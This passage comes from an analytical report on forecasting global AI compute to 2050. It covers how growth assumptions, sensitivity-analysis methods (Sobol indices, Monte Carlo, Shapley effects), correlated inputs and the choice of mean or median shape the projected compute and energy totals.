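| Half-life of 10 years | 45,000-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.19-fold |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10²⁵ | 330-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | none |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10²⁷ | 33,000-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | none |

Excluding the first row, the largest total is about 11,000 times the smallest, although every run has the same starting value and initial growth rate. Some of these totals may be impossible. The run in which growth drops in 2030 would need 4.9 TW of data centres even if energy efficiency improved 200-fold, and the run in which it drops in 2035 would need 89 TW.

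Other errors look small compared with this range. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world stock of more than 15 million H100e that needed over 10 GW. Epoch AI later put the stock at the end of 2025 at 20 million, so starting from the older figure would make the 2050 total 25% too low. Treating the 10 GW as the power of whole facilities would be a larger error, because 10 GW at 10¹² FLOP/J gives only a third of the baseline's starting value.

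The next table converts such errors into years of delay in the abrupt drop, at a factor of 1.8 a year.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the 2050 total | Equivalent delay in the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock of 20 instead of 15 million H100e | 1.3-fold | 0.5 years |
| Starting stock twice as high | 2-fold | 1.2 years |
| Utilisation of 80% instead of 20% | 4-fold | 2.4 years |
| Final efficiency gain of 200-fold instead of 16-fold, with power fixed | 12.5-fold | 4.4 years |
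| Growth of 1.5-fold instead of 1.3-fold a year after 2030 | 17-fold | 4.9 years |
| Drop in 2035 instead of 2028 | 58-fold | 7 years |
| Half-life of 10 instead of 3 years | 870-fold | 11.7 years |

Final efficiency matters this much only if electricity is the binding limit. Under a fixed ceiling on compute, an error in the starting stock would change when compute levels off but not the total for 2050.

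### Stock and cumulative compute

The stock in 2050 is the starting value multiplied by each year's growth factor, so a doubling in 2027 raises it as much as one in 2047. Cumulative compute is the sum of yearly levels, so the years with the highest levels make up most of it. The table gives the operations that chips could perform at peak speed from early 2026 to early 2050. At 35% utilisation, they would perform about a third as many.

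| Rule | Stock in 2050 (FLOP/s) | Cumulative peak compute (FLOP) | Share before 2035 | Share in 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to 1.4 in 2030 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 × 10³⁴ | 0.6% | 81% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 × 10³⁵ | 0.9% | 40% |
| Half-life of 5 years | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10³³ | 5% | 45% |
| Half-life of 3 years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10³² | 16% | 31% |

The top two rows end with nearly the same stock, but the logistic path performs more than four times as many operations by 2050 because it is close to its ceiling from the early 2040s. The two scenarios can therefore be treated as equal when estimating how many AI systems could run at once in 2050, but not when estimating the total electricity used or AI work done by then.

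In the scenario with a drop in 2030, the four years of fast growth contribute only 0.04% of all operations, but they greatly increase the cumulative total because they raise the level of every later year 39-fold.

### Varying one input or many

A modeller can test which assumptions matter by changing one input while holding the others at their central values. Kim and colleagues did this with price and income elasticities. The method takes little work and is easy to explain, but it doesn't test the effect of changing several inputs at once.

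*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, by Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, shows how much an analysis misses when it changes only one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations can be pictured as points in a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, and all the tested points lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers with sensitivity or uncertainty analyses and found that 42% did not explore the combinations properly.

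*Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) gives four scenarios for AI's electricity use in 2030, ranging from 7 to 1,436 TWh. It then varies two multipliers, one for the energy used in running models rather than training them and one for energy used outside the data centre. It does this only for the second-highest scenario, of 134 TWh, and gets a range of 28 to 530 TWh. Because the multipliers apply equally to every scenario, the same test would raise the highest to about 5,700 TWh and lower the lowest to 1.4 TWh. The full range would then be 4,000-fold, compared with 200-fold for the four scenarios alone.

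Joint simulation, often called the Monte Carlo method, covers combinations of uncertain inputs. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, then draws a value for every input and calculates the total, repeating the draw and calculation thousands of times. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses 5,000 such runs to estimate data centres' electricity use, with random opening dates, ramp-up times, load factors and cooling overheads. It keeps emissions per unit of electricity fixed, so its emissions ranges leave out that source of uncertainty.

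### Variance shares

After a joint simulation, a modeller can ask how much of the spread comes from each input. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

Sᵢ = variance of the average result for each value of input i ÷ total variance

Saltelli and colleagues describe this as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that input's true value were known.

The abrupt-drop rule is simple enough that the indices can be calculated by hand. The values in the table are for independent inputs with illustrative standard deviations, and the variance is that of delivered compute measured in orders of magnitude.

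| Input | Central value | One standard deviation | Effect on the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the drop | 2032 | 3 years | 5.7-fold | 61.1% |
| Growth after the drop | 1.40-fold | 1.31 to 1.50 | 3.5-fold | 31.2% |
| Starting stock | 3 × 10²² FLOP/s | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.4% |
| Utilisation | 35% | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.4% |
| Growth before the drop | 2.5-fold | 2.39 to 2.62 | 1.3-fold | 1.5% |
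| Interactions | – | – | – | 1.3% |

The total has a standard deviation of 0.97 orders of magnitude, so a typical error is nearly a factor of ten. The date of the slowdown and the growth rate after it together account for 92% of the variance. Better counts of today's chips would barely reduce it.

The interactions arise because an earlier drop leaves the later growth rate in effect for longer. Raising that rate from 1.40 to 1.50 multiplies the total by 4.3 if growth drops in 2029 and by 2.8 if it drops in 2035. The interactions have a small effect in this model. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) varies groups of inputs one at a time and warns that this comparison cannot measure their exact contributions because it omits interactions.

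### When inputs move together

Power, efficiency and spending are not independent inputs, because all three describe the same data centres. Equipping a kilowatt of capacity now costs about $30,000. If equipment lasts five years, spending of $300 billion a year can sustain 50 GW. A simulation that sampled spending and power separately might combine $300 billion a year with 820 GW, a tenth of projected electricity in 2050. Multiplying that power by efficiency would count 16 times as much hardware as the buyers could afford, unless the price per kilowatt had fallen 16-fold.

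A consistent model calculates how much compute the budget could buy and how much the available power could run, then takes the lower figure. This also lowers the central estimate. If the two limits are independent, have the same median, and are each uncertain by half an order of magnitude, the median of the lower one is only 53% of their shared median.

The correlation between power and efficiency also changes the width of the range for compute. In the next table, power and efficiency each have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and compute is their product.

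| Correlation of power and efficiency | 95% range of compute, highest ÷ lowest | Mean ÷ median | Sum of first-order Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 90 | 1.9 | 50% |
| 0 | 590 | 3.8 | 100% |
| +0.5 | 2,500 | 7.3 | 150% |

The correlation between power and chip efficiency could be positive or negative. If AI is very profitable, companies will pay for both power stations and chip research, so power and efficiency will rise together. If demand for computing is limited, better chips will reduce the need for power. Treating power and efficiency as independent assumes that these effects cancel exactly.

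The last column shows why Sobol indices can't be read as shares of the variance when inputs are correlated. If efficiency and power are positively correlated, knowing the efficiency also gives information about the power, so their indices both count some of the same variance. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) therefore lists Sobol indices among the methods that require independent inputs.

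*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines an alternative from game theory. An input's Shapley effect is the additional share of the variance it explains when it is learned, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. In the example with a correlation of +0.5, the input learned first explains 75% of the variance and the other explains the remaining 25%, so each has a Shapley effect of 50%. The calculation takes more computing, but this is manageable for a compute scenario because it has few inputs.

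Modellers can avoid some of the problem by sampling more basic quantities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) samples six inputs independently and calculates two ratios that share a denominator, so the ratios are correlated without any extra assumption. Modellers of compute growth could similarly sample the speed, price and power use of future chips, so that price-performance and energy efficiency rise together whenever chips become faster.

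### Mean and median

When inputs multiply one another, the results are lopsided, with a few very large outcomes far above the rest. If the logarithm of compute follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude,

mean ÷ median = e^[(s × ln 10)² ÷ 2]

With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about the spread of the abrupt-drop model above, the mean is e^2.65, or about 14, times the median. One outcome in eight exceeds the mean, and the top 1% of outcomes contribute about half of it. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the mean would be 40,000 times the median.

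The mean is therefore very sensitive to what the modeller assumes about extreme outcomes. If physical limits capped every outcome at 100 times the median, the mean would fall from 14 to about 8 times the median. A cap at 10 times the median would reduce the mean to 3 times the median, and neither cap would change the median itself.

A simulation also needs many runs to estimate such a mean. With 5,000 runs and a spread of one order of magnitude, the standard error is 20%, and quadrupling the runs to 20,000 only halves it. *Typical-query energy figures* has a similar problem in forecasting institutions' electricity use, because rare requests use a great deal of energy. It simulates those separately, with 20,000 requests per set.

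Whether to report the mean or the median depends on how the figure will be used. The forecast of an institution's annual consumption uses the mean because that consumption is the sum of all its requests, and means, unlike medians, can be added. Shiller's demand forecast puts the number of digital minds in 2050 at 1.3 billion at the median and 12.1 billion at the mean, about nine times as many. The lower figure is a sum of medians for separate product types, which is usually below the median of the total when the forecasts are skewed. Virtual friends and assistants account for much of the median total, while AI researchers and employees, which may never exist in large numbers as digital minds, are prominent in the mean.

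### Why energy totals span a narrower range

For the middle socioeconomic pathway, Fan and colleagues' highest energy figure for 2050 is 5.6 times their lowest, whereas Shiller's published compute totals differ 30,000-fold. This is partly because uncertainty about efficiency widens the compute range without necessarily widening the energy range. Shiller's lowest and highest scenarios differ 512-fold in price-performance and 50-fold in the dollar value of production. If energy efficiency rose as fast as price-performance, the 512-fold difference would cancel out in the conversion from compute to electricity, and the scenarios would differ only about 50-fold in power.

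The totals also can't diverge as much when growth is slower. Fan and colleagues' bounds correspond to average growth of 2.4% to 9.6% a year from 2024 to 2050. In the runs above that include a slowdown, compute grows by an average of 18% to 74% a year.

The remaining difference comes from the choice of scenarios. Fan and colleagues base their bounds on two historical periods, whereas Shiller's scenarios range from no growth in chip production to a fiftyfold expansion.

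Energy projections can differ by much more. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and found projections for 2030 that ranged from just over 200 to nearly 8,000 TWh, a factor of almost 40. Even for 2023, which had already passed, studies they rated as high quality gave 210 to 440 TWh, and those they rated as low quality gave 480 to 2,000 TWh. The low-rated studies all extrapolated from a stand-in for computing, such as internet traffic, while many of the high-rated ones counted equipment. The few-fold range for 2050 therefore partly reflects Fan and colleagues' decision to start from equipment-based estimates.

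### What a scenario has to disclose

Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting data centres' energy use more than five years ahead, though Kamiya later co-wrote Fan and colleagues' projection to 2050. For longer projections, Kamiya and Coroamă's review recommends several scenarios, clear system boundaries, cited data and results in a table. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) adds that analysts should publish the data behind their electricity figures, state which types of data centre the figures cover, and justify choosing those figures over other available projections.

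The statement that compute "grows 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and 40% a year after that" does not give enough detail to calculate total compute. Each row of the table describes something the statement does not specify.

| Missing detail | Possible effect on the 2050 total |
|---|---|
| Whether fast growth ends at the start or the end of 2030 | 1.8-fold |
| Whether the rates apply to the stock or to production, with chips lasting five years | 1.7-fold |
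| Whether 40% is a yearly increase or a continuously compounded rate, which adds 49% a year | 3.6-fold |
| Whether the total is peak or delivered compute, at 35% utilisation | 2.9-fold |
| Number format, and dense or sparse ratings | 4-fold |

Together, these ambiguities allow readings of the same sentence that differ by a factor of about 100. For a gradual slowdown, the author must also state the half-life or the ceiling and the evidence for it. For a simulated total, the author must state the distribution of each input, the assumed correlations, the number of draws, and whether the headline figure is a mean or a median.

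Authors should also publish the stock, production, power and spending for intermediate years. Readers can then compare the first few years with new data and see when a scenario starts to need more electricity or money than the world is likely to provide. They can also find arithmetic mistakes. Shiller's totals at five-year intervals were enough to show that the growth rates did not match the stated doublings.
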